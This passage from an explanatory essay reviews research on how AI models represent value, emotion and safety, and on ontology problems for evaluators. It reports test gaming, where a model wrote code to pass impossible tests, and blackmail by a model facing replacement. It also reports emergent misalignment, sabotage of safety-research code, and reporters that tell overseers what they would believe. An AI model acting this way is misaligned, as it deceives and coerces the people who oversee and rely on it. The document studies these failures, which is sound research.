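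This second probe can also act as an evaluator. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four continuations and the probe picked one. Across three models, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. The planner can thus supply part of its own evaluator, but that evaluator will probably miss the same errors the planner does.

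### Silencing the units

To find out whether a model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero. They used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, and which normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. In this model, 1% of a layer is about 36 numbers out of 3,584. The table gives the accuracy after silencing the same share of neurons chosen in different ways:

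| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons that predict the next token | Neurons with the largest weights | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

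Wanda is a standard method that uses the size of both weights and activity to find the most important parts of a network. Xu and colleagues also tried four other kinds of influential component in layer 2. The most damaging lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

They then tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on multiple-choice science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed much less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

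Layer 2 also showed the smallest loss in mathematics. After silencing in layer 5, the model solved almost nothing. Xu and colleagues report no test of factual recall for that layer, so the silencing may have broken the model in general.

Even in layer 2, answer length could also explain the contrast. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer takes a few. Suppose silencing gave every token a 0.2% chance of an error the model couldn't recover from. A 350-token solution would avoid such errors only about half the time, but a five-token answer would avoid them 99% of the time. Damage unrelated to reward could then look specific to reasoning. A control task that requires long answers but little reasoning, such as copying out a text, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

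Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary. They don't know whether probes trained on different sets of answers would select the same neurons, or how much the selected neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The second doubt is serious because a probe can learn more quickly from large inputs, and removing large activations from a network is likely to disrupt it.

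These results concern only value estimates. The researchers trained the probe with success defined as a right answer, and a network could predict right answers without any tendency to prefer them. If the neurons do carry this prediction, though, engineers could not remove it from this model without also removing much of the model's mathematical ability.

### Good forecasts and bad choices

A model can also choose badly even when a good value estimate is available in its hidden state. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models moving through a grid of 25 cells towards a goal. The models saw only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything they had found so far. They often went back and forth between the same cells. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, did this on 81% of the maps and reached the goal on only 13%.

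Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move by the shortest remaining path to the goal, given the obstacles found so far. They trained a linear probe to read these values from the model's hidden state just before it chose a move, then tested the probe on new maps. The model chose a worse move while the probe ranked the best move first in 34 to 58% of all the states they examined, depending on the model. Among only the states where the model chose wrongly, the probe was right more than 95% of the time.

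The result was similar but weaker in WebShop, a simulated online shop. There, Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on a product by having the model continue shopping from that point 40 times and averaging its final scores. When the model chose the worse of two products, the probe identified the better one 79 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe trained on correct values might do some of the calculation itself. Another probe could recover the whole map of the grid exactly in 72 to 80% of cases, so the information needed for that calculation was available. But a linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it is poorly suited to finding paths. The value probe also worked where a known obstacle forced a detour and straight-line distance gave the wrong answer. This supports Luo and colleagues' view that the models themselves work out something about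 the value of each move.

As with the widespread reward signals in the brain, the models might not use this information, so Luo and colleagues tried to change the choices. Pushing the hidden state in the direction that the probe reads had small and inconsistent effects. A second method worked better. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked, and recorded how the hidden state and the decoded values changed together. From these pairs they fitted a matrix $B$ such that

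$$\Delta h \approx B \, \Delta v$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in the hidden state and $\Delta v$ the change in the values of the four moves. To make a model favour the move that the probe ranked highest, they added the corresponding $B\,\Delta v$ to its hidden state. For the shop, they fitted $B$ to pairs of products instead.

| Model | States with a worse move chosen and the best move ranked first by the probe | Grid success, before and after | Shop score, before and after |
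|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 58.3% | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 37.5% | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 34.2% | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The grid results come from 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS is six maps. Luo and colleagues also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move according to the probe, which may account for part of the improvement. The experiment does show that the estimates were good enough to improve the models' choices when used to guide them.

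### Comparison with patients who know and don't act

These models resemble EVR, who could list sensible options and still chose badly. They are even more like the patients in the vending-machine experiment, who rated a food as unwanted but kept pressing the key for it. In each case, information about value was present but did not control the action.

The comparison also fails because the patients said what they knew, while the models' estimates came from a probe that the researchers had trained on the right answers. A fairer test would ask a model in words which move is better, then check whether it makes that move.

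The patients had also lost an ability they had before their injury, whereas the models may never have had a reliable connection between these estimates and their moves, since little of their training would have involved choosing moves on a grid. vmPFC damage also seems to impair the calculation of context-specific value, but the models' hidden states appear to contain such a value, which has too little influence on their moves. A working evaluator disconnected from the planner would be a better analogy than a damaged evaluator.

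The models' estimates, like the neurons that forecast right answers, predict results by a standard that the researchers chose. If a model doesn't take the shortest path to a goal, that doesn't show that it has a different goal.

### Representations of emotion

Some internal representations affect what a model says it prefers, which brings them closer to values. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they averaged the model's hidden states over that word's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left an *emotion vector* for each word. Adding this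 vector to a hidden state, which is called *steering*, strengthens the representation of that emotion.

The researchers then gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64 and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. They converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while the correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

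To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with each vector closely followed its original correlation with the model's preferences.

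The scores don't show whether steering changed the model's standard or its belief about the activity. The researchers applied the vectors to the words that described each activity, so the model may have represented the activity itself as more pleasant. The table-clearing robot's estimates were ambiguous in the same way. The model also only answered questions about the activities and didn't carry them out.

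The effects extend to the model's behavior in simulated tasks. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. After failing, it noticed that all the tests had a property that allowed a shortcut, and it wrote code that passed them without solving the general problem. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

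Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text could have missed what was driving the behaviour.

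In another test, an early version of the model played an office assistant who was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs. The "desperate" vector raised this rate, and the "calm" vector lowered it. Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate amount of "anger" led to more blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

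Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, or that its mechanisms resemble those of human emotion. The vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, including the emotions of characters in a story, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state. Their method could extract many other concepts, so they don't give emotions a special status. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary on the study by Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in brains.

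Like the biases that reward models inherit, the emotion vectors come from pretraining. Later training changes when they become active. In this model, it made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. Developers who adjust an assistant's values are therefore working with concepts that the network learned by predicting human writing.

### The search for a safety subspace

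If training stored a model's standards in a separate part of the network, engineers could protect that part whenever they taught the model something new. *Safety training*, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is a convenient case to study. Later fine-tuning can undo it, even when the new data is harmless.

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. Researchers can break this change down into directions, each a particular pattern of increases and decreases, and rank them by how much of the change they account for. A set of such directions is a *subspace*. Several proposed defences assume that a model's safety lies in a separate subspace, so a filter could block changes there while allowing useful ones.

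Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed each model. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay in those directions. Directions specific to safety should have contained a larger share of the harmful change than of the mathematical one, but these contained about the same share of both. Changes in these directions had larger effects than equally large changes in random ones, but they increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

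Next, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and tried to filter out the harm. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, unfiltered training raised accuracy in mathematics from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. With one intermediate filter, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69, so the filter removed about two-thirds of the gain in mathematics and somewhat more than half of the added harm. In general, the gain in mathematics and the harm fell together.

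The researchers also compared the changes with one another, because the safety directions might have been the wrong ones to examine. Safety training and harmful training push a model's behaviour in opposite ways, and if both acted on a dedicated safety subspace, their directions should overlap most. Instead, useful and harmful training overlapped most in models that had gone through general alignment training, while useful and safety training overlapped most in models that had been trained for safety alone. Similarly, the hidden states for two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

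This is evidence of entanglement in trained behaviour, and it bears on values more directly than a forecast of right answers does. But refusing harmful requests is only a rough indicator of a standard. The study also measured ability mainly through mathematics and looked only for linear subspaces.

An earlier result seems to contradict the part about hidden states. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the hidden states controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

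The two findings are compatible because one direction would hardly affect Ponkshe and colleagues' measure, which averages the overlap over all the main directions in a set of hidden states. With 50 main directions, one that only harmful prompts share can raise the average by at most 0.02. A separate direction for refusal can therefore exist even though the representations behind it are mostly shared. Such a direction is closer to a filter on answers than to a set of values, since removing it doesn't give the model a new goal.

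### Emergent misalignment

Changing one trained behaviour can change others that seem unrelated. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow task made the model behave worse in general.

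In a control experiment, the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned, so learning to write the code can't have been enough to cause the misalignment. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever wrote it, since it is a betrayal to slip flaws into someone's program without warning but not to provide them for a class.

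Follow-up studies found the effect with other kinds of data and in much smaller models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. Soligo and colleagues then took a direction from the hidden states of one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different bad advice. This greatly reduced their misalignment too.

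Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature inside a language model that activates on the words of morally dubious characters. Changing the feature's strength changed how misaligned the model was. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore its alignment.

Errors in an evaluator can start the same process. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned full reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. When the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Overrating a plan can therefore do harm beyond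 the plan's own effects, because rewarding the plan may change what the planner later pursues.

These experiments concern values, or at least the standards a model expresses and acts on, rather than forecasts. They suggest that a model's values are linked to one another, so a developer who changes one standard, such as how careful the model is with code, may shift many others. The same link makes repair easier than it would be if each standard had to be corrected separately. The experiments are only weak evidence that values are linked to abilities, since the misaligned models still wrote coherent text.

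### The alignment tax

Even when training instils the intended values, a model may lose some of its abilities. Researchers call this loss the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on tests of general ability, and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the model's weights before and after safety training. The decline that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT is an example.

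Sun and colleagues argue that part of the tax comes from interference. Training moves the weights in the direction that improves safety fastest, and some of that movement may also worsen an ability. Their method removes the harmful part of each step. They take about 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers and calculate the *gradient* for each set, which is the direction in which the model's error on those examples changes fastest. From these gradients they derive perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length 1. If $g$ is the gradient for safety, they train with

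$$\tilde{g} = g - \langle g, u_1 \rangle u_1 - \langle g, u_2 \rangle u_2$$

where $\langle g, u \rangle$ measures how far $g$ points along $u$. Suppose a model had only two weights, the safety gradient was (3, 4), and the single direction to protect was (1, 0). The method would train with (0, 4). Safety would still improve, though more slowly, and a small step wouldn't affect the protected ability.

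The table gives some of the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Safety in real conversations (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
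| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Robustness to misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

The method reduced the drop in instruction-following from 12.4 points to 0.4 with almost no loss of safety, though broad knowledge declined slightly more than under ordinary training. With a Llama model, the drop in instruction-following shrank from 24 points to about 10, but the model was less safe than under ordinary training on both safety tests in the table.

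Sun and colleagues summarise the Qwen results as a rise in "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%. Average gain is the mean relative change on ten tests, and about 86% of the rise comes from SimpleQA, where the model answers 3% of the questions correctly instead of 0.5%. The individual scores are better evidence, and Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on them.

This is the best evidence here that developers can change trained behaviour with less damage to abilities. Sun and colleagues protect a few directions that matter for chosen abilities and let safety training use all the rest. This doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who looked for directions that belong to safety alone. Sun and colleagues have to keep recalculating the protected directions. In a test without updates, the score on SimpleQA fell to 1.5, about the same as with no protection. An ability therefore doesn't seem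 to have a fixed set of directions that engineers could identify once and then leave alone.

The method also guarantees little, because a step at right angles to a gradient leaves the error unchanged only if the step is tiny, and many steps can add up to a real loss. It doesn't deliberately protect abilities missing from the reference examples. Protecting only helpfulness, for example, did little for truthfulness. In one comparison, the calculations raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, which was still less than the time needed when 10,000 examples of general data were mixed in.

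### Training that confines an ability to chosen weights

Engineers can also try to create a separation during training instead of looking for one afterwards. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced *gradient routing*, in which the engineer decides which weights each piece of training data can change. For example, texts about virology might change only one chosen block of weights, while all other texts train the rest of the network. Deleting that block after training removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

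The method can work even when some labels are missing. Once a block has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject tend to strengthen the same block, because it is already active when the model processes them. In 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues used a refined version to confine knowledge of biology to part of a small language model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted that part, the model needed about seven times as much training to relearn biology as a model that had learned it normally and then been fine-tuned to forget it.

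These results show that entanglement depends partly on how engineers train a network. But they concern knowledge, and removing knowledge can also weaken a model's ability to apply its values. For example, removing a model's knowledge of chemistry would stop it from explaining how to make chlorine gas, but also from warning a user who is about to mix bleach with vinegar.

Cloud and colleagues came closer to separating values in a small grid world. They trained an agent to reach two kinds of target and routed the learning for each kind to its own part of the network. They could then steer the agent away from one kind of target by turning down the corresponding part. This changed one goal independently of the other, but the agent had only two goals, and both had clear labels. Labels would be much harder to supply for a language model, because people can sort text by subject more easily than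 by the values a model would learn from it. A model trained on a novel about a swindler might learn to deceive, to recognise deception or to disapprove of it, and an engineer would have to decide which weights the novel may change before knowing which of these the model will learn.

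## When the evaluator and the world model use different concepts

Even a separate evaluator depends on the world model's *ontology*, the set of concepts or variables the model uses to describe the world. If the ontology changes, it may no longer contain anything that an evaluator built for the old one can score.

Suppose an evaluator gives one point for every diamond, and the world model describes the world as a list of solid objects, each with a material. The evaluator counts the objects whose material is diamond. With more training, the world model starts to describe only atoms and the bonds between them because this makes its predictions more accurate, and its output no longer contains any objects for the evaluator to count.

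An engineer could write a new rule, for example one that defines a diamond as a group of carbon atoms that each bond to four others. But atoms at the surface have fewer carbon neighbours, and most natural diamonds contain some nitrogen. The engineer would also have to decide whether to count the coating on a drill bit, or a speck of a hundred atoms. If somebody removed the atoms of a one-carat stone one at a time, starting from about 10²², the list of atoms wouldn't show when it stopped being a diamond. The old evaluator's past scores don't settle these cases, because it never scored cases like these.

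### Translating a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an *ontological crisis* and proposed a way to resolve it. The agent looks for a map $\phi$ from the states of its new model to the states of its old one, then scores each new state by the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s) \, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

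The map gives probabilities because a new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

A good map should let either model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings:

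$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1} \, T_0^x \, \phi \qquad\qquad A_1 \approx A_0 \, \phi$$

Here $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, $A$ holds the sensor readings to expect in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The map back, $\phi^{-1}$, doesn't have to be an exact inverse. De Blanc adds the same requirements in the other direction and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

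He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five places. The best map from ten searches matches each end to the same end as before, and the second and fourth new places to the second and third old ones. It splits the middle place almost equally between those two old places.

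For de Blanc's goal, this gives the sensible answer that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. The table applies his map to this goal and two others, with scores listed from left to right.

| Goal | Scores in the old model | Scores in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the third place | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0 |
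| Seek a charger in the second place and avoid a hazard in the third | 0, 10, −10, 0 | 0, 10, 0.07, −10, 0 |

The second goal could have meant the third place from the left or the second from the right. These were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one. The map favors the second from the right, for reasons unrelated to what the designer wanted.

With the third goal, the middle place gets a score close to zero, as if it were harmless and useless. That score is an average of 10 and −10, neither of which is close to zero. No observation could tell the agent whether the middle place is "really" the old second place or the old third one, whereas an agent that doesn't know whether a cup is full can look inside. Translating the middle place into the old model and back returns it only 28% of the time, although de Blanc describes the round trip as nearly recovering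 the original information.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His searches also found several local optima, so an agent's values could depend on where its search started. He rejects defining goals in terms of sensor readings, which would avoid the problem because they stay the same when the model changes. His reason is that designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate its readings instead.

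### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc assumed that engineers could inspect both models, but with human values, one of the models is in somebody's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people mostly value *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe. For example, Anna wants her friend to be happy, which is different from wanting to see a smile, and she infers that happiness from what she sees.

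Wentworth's simplified person picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\, u(z) \mid \text{do}(a) \,]$$

where $z$ stands for the latent variables in the person's own model, $M$, and $\text{do}(a)$ means that the person takes action $a$. An assistant could use $M$ to work out what would satisfy this person, but it would then inherit every mistake in $M$. It also couldn't consider effects for which $M$ has no terms, as genetic engineering might have had no place in a premodern person's view of the world. If the assistant uses its own, better model instead, the variables in $z$ may not exist there, and $u$ has no input. In Wentworth's extreme example, a person values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing the assistant does can make them happy, and persuading the person that they are happy isn't what the person wanted.

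Many concepts are easier to translate than "ghost". Trees form a repeated pattern, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. We lack a general method for telling concepts like "tree" from concepts like "ghost", and for finding what the tree-like concepts refer to.

Observing people's behaviour won't supply this method. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's values without assumptions about the person's mistakes. Wentworth's problem remains even if the person makes no mistakes in reasoning, because choices depend only on what the person believes. Anna may care about strangers whom her actions will never affect, and none of her choices could show it. Asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds has a similar weakness. If she gives a low rank only to worlds where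 she notices news reports of a mass grave, the assistant may conclude that she wants to keep killings out of the news.

### Reporting facts and reporting beliefs

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied how to train a network to report a fact when people can judge only appearances. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the forecasts, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake would look perfect on camera. But the predictor has to take the swap into account to forecast the video correctly, so its variables should contain information about the swap.

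Engineers could therefore train a second network, the *reporter*, to use these variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on such cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is on the pedestal.
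- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that belief.

If a plan fools the camera, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes". Training may even favour the simulator. Suppose the people who labelled 1,000 training questions got 10 wrong. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 990.

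*Ontology identification* is the part of this problem that arises when the predictor reasons with variables unlike the ones people use, and engineers have to find out how the two sets correspond. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, since the translator has to convert only a few concepts while the simulator has to model a whole person. But if the predictor reasons about atoms and the question is how many people are in a room, the conversion could be more complicated than the model of a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, from a contest, to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's variables as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video.

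These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. They think a clean switch from objects to atoms is unlikely, and worry more about networks whose internal calculations match no human concept. In 2021 they couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

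### A fixed cost and a changing world model

LeCun's architecture has a fixed intrinsic cost and a world model that keeps learning, so it faces both problems. The cost takes as input the state of the world, which comes from the perception module or from the world model's predictions. Training can change what the numbers in that state represent, but the cost must stay fixed.

Suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first measures how distressed nearby people are, and the second measures how far the robot is from the sink. The intrinsic cost is ten times the first number, so a state of (0.9, 0.1) costs 9. If retraining the network reverses the order of the numbers, the same state becomes (0.1, 0.9) and its cost falls to 1, although the people are just as distressed.

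JEPA training gives the network no reason to avoid such a swap. It minimises the distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one:

$$\| P(E(x), a) - E(x') \|^2$$

$E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $x'$ is what the robot observes after action $a$ in situation $x$. If the encoder swaps two numbers in its embeddings, or applies any rotation to the embedding space, and the predictor changes to match, every distance and the training error stay the same. A network that continues training from its current weights will probably drift gradually, but one retrained from a new random start could arrange its numbers quite differently.

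Some terms in the cost function are safer than others. A term for low battery power could take its input straight from a voltmeter, whose readings don't change in meaning. No such instrument exists for the social terms. If engineers train them on people's labels of video frames, as Byrnes guessed in his criticism of LeCun, these terms may learn to score what the raters would believe, as the human simulator does. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot keeps people on a heroin drip and they praise it for doing so, which gets the top score on every label for joy, company and praise.

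Existing planners mostly avoid drift. Those that take a picture as their goal pass it through the same encoder as everything else, so swapping two numbers in the encoder's output changes the goal and the prediction in the same way. Other changes to the encoder can still alter the distance between the goal and the prediction. The experiments in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* kept the encoder and world model fixed throughout, which prevents drift but also stops the world model from learning anything new.

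Engineers could also apply de Blanc's idea and translate each new state into the old model before scoring it. Even if they could find a good translation for states made of long lists of continuous numbers, the scores would not reflect any distinction that the old model lacked. For example, if only the new model can tell a grimace of pain from a grimace of effort, the translation would merge the two.

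### Concepts that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts can't disappear when one model replaces another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

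- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, one part gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Measuring either of two distant portions of the gas gives the temperature. Given the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

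If Alice's variable is a natural latent, and Bob's variables also satisfy mediation, then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. This is because the parts share any information that each reveals on its own, and Bob's variables capture everything the parts share. The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could satisfy mediation by using the raw data of $X_1$ as his latent variable, and Alice's variable would then be a function of his only if $X_1$ alone reveals it.

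The results also hold approximately. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches will usually agree. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other. Wentworth and Lorell use this to calculate that anyone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about a batch's result. That is roughly the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question when one answer has a 98.4% chance of being right.

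"Diamond" probably comes close to being a natural latent. Either of two samples from the same stone shows that it is carbon in a diamond lattice, and given that fact, the vibrations of distant atoms are nearly independent. A model of atoms that predicts measurements on both samples must therefore contain the information that the stone is a diamond, even if no single variable represents it.

The proof doesn't give the function that recovers the concept. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. In the vault example, a natural latent guarantees that a direct translator could exist, but not that training would find it.

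Natural latents also don't always exist. Two parts have an exact natural latent only if each part alone determines some quantity and the parts are independent given that quantity. People value many things that may not fit this pattern. For example, no sample from a diamond reveals whether it belongs to Anna, though records and witnesses might. Whether most human values depend on natural latents is an open empirical question.

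### Similar concepts in different networks

Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to settle on natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that fully account for how one part of the world relates to another. As evidence that different minds already share concepts, they note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that engineers can merge parts of different networks.

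A 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether they treated the same inputs as similar. More capable vision networks agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision networks. But the agreement between language and vision reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong.

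A fixed evaluator could still fail even if two networks agreed perfectly on this measure. Swapping the numbers in the same two positions of every embedding leaves all similarities unchanged, so the robot's networks before and after the swap would score 1, but the intrinsic cost would still be wrong. Convergence makes a translation easier to build, but someone still has to build it. The evidence for convergence also comes largely from networks that learned from pictures and text made by people. Christiano and colleagues think networks might become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

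### Retraining the evaluator along with the world model

Engineers can retrain the evaluator whenever the world model changes. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) describes a robot planner that trains the two together. Its evaluator learns to rank plans from comparisons between good and bad ones, including failures from the robot's own attempts. This training also shapes the encoder that the world model uses. That keeps the evaluator and the world model consistent, but changing the evaluator's training data also changes the concepts available for prediction. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* describes a method with a similar tradeoff, which shapes distances between embeddings to reflect value.

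A check that relies only on such a system's own representations can miss a shift in what they mean. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compares the cost that a planner predicts for a plan with the cost it calculates after carrying the plan out. A training method that made actions easier to recover from the embeddings raised the rank correlation between the two costs from about 0.16, for an ordinary JEPA model, to about 0.40. Both costs come from the model's own encoder, so the paper uses success at the physical task as a separate test. If an encoder gave a real diamond and a fake one the same embedding, the predicted and actual costs could agree perfectly even if the vault contained a fake.

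Engineers could keep the evaluator more independent by storing the standard outside both networks, as a fixed set of human-labelled recordings. After each update to the world model, they would fit a new evaluator to the same set. This would correct simple drift, including the swapped numbers. However, the labels cover only situations that people have already judged, and the new evaluator might extend those judgements to new situations differently from the old one.

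### Byrnes's account of the brain

Brains also have to connect fixed needs to learned concepts. A person can want to get out of debt, but genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent debt. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests how the brain might do this, dividing it into a *Learning Subsystem* and a *Steering Subsystem*. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, and its outputs are useless at first. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains innate circuits. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, along with the cortex and striatum, whereas LeCun compares the amygdala to his fixed intrinsic cost.

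In Byrnes's account, the innate circuits do their own simple sensory processing and don't rely on learned concepts. For a mouse, a dark shape that expands overhead often means a bird of prey. The visual cortex may learn to recognise this pattern, but nobody can predict which neurons will do so. The escape reaction therefore uses the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes visual input separately.

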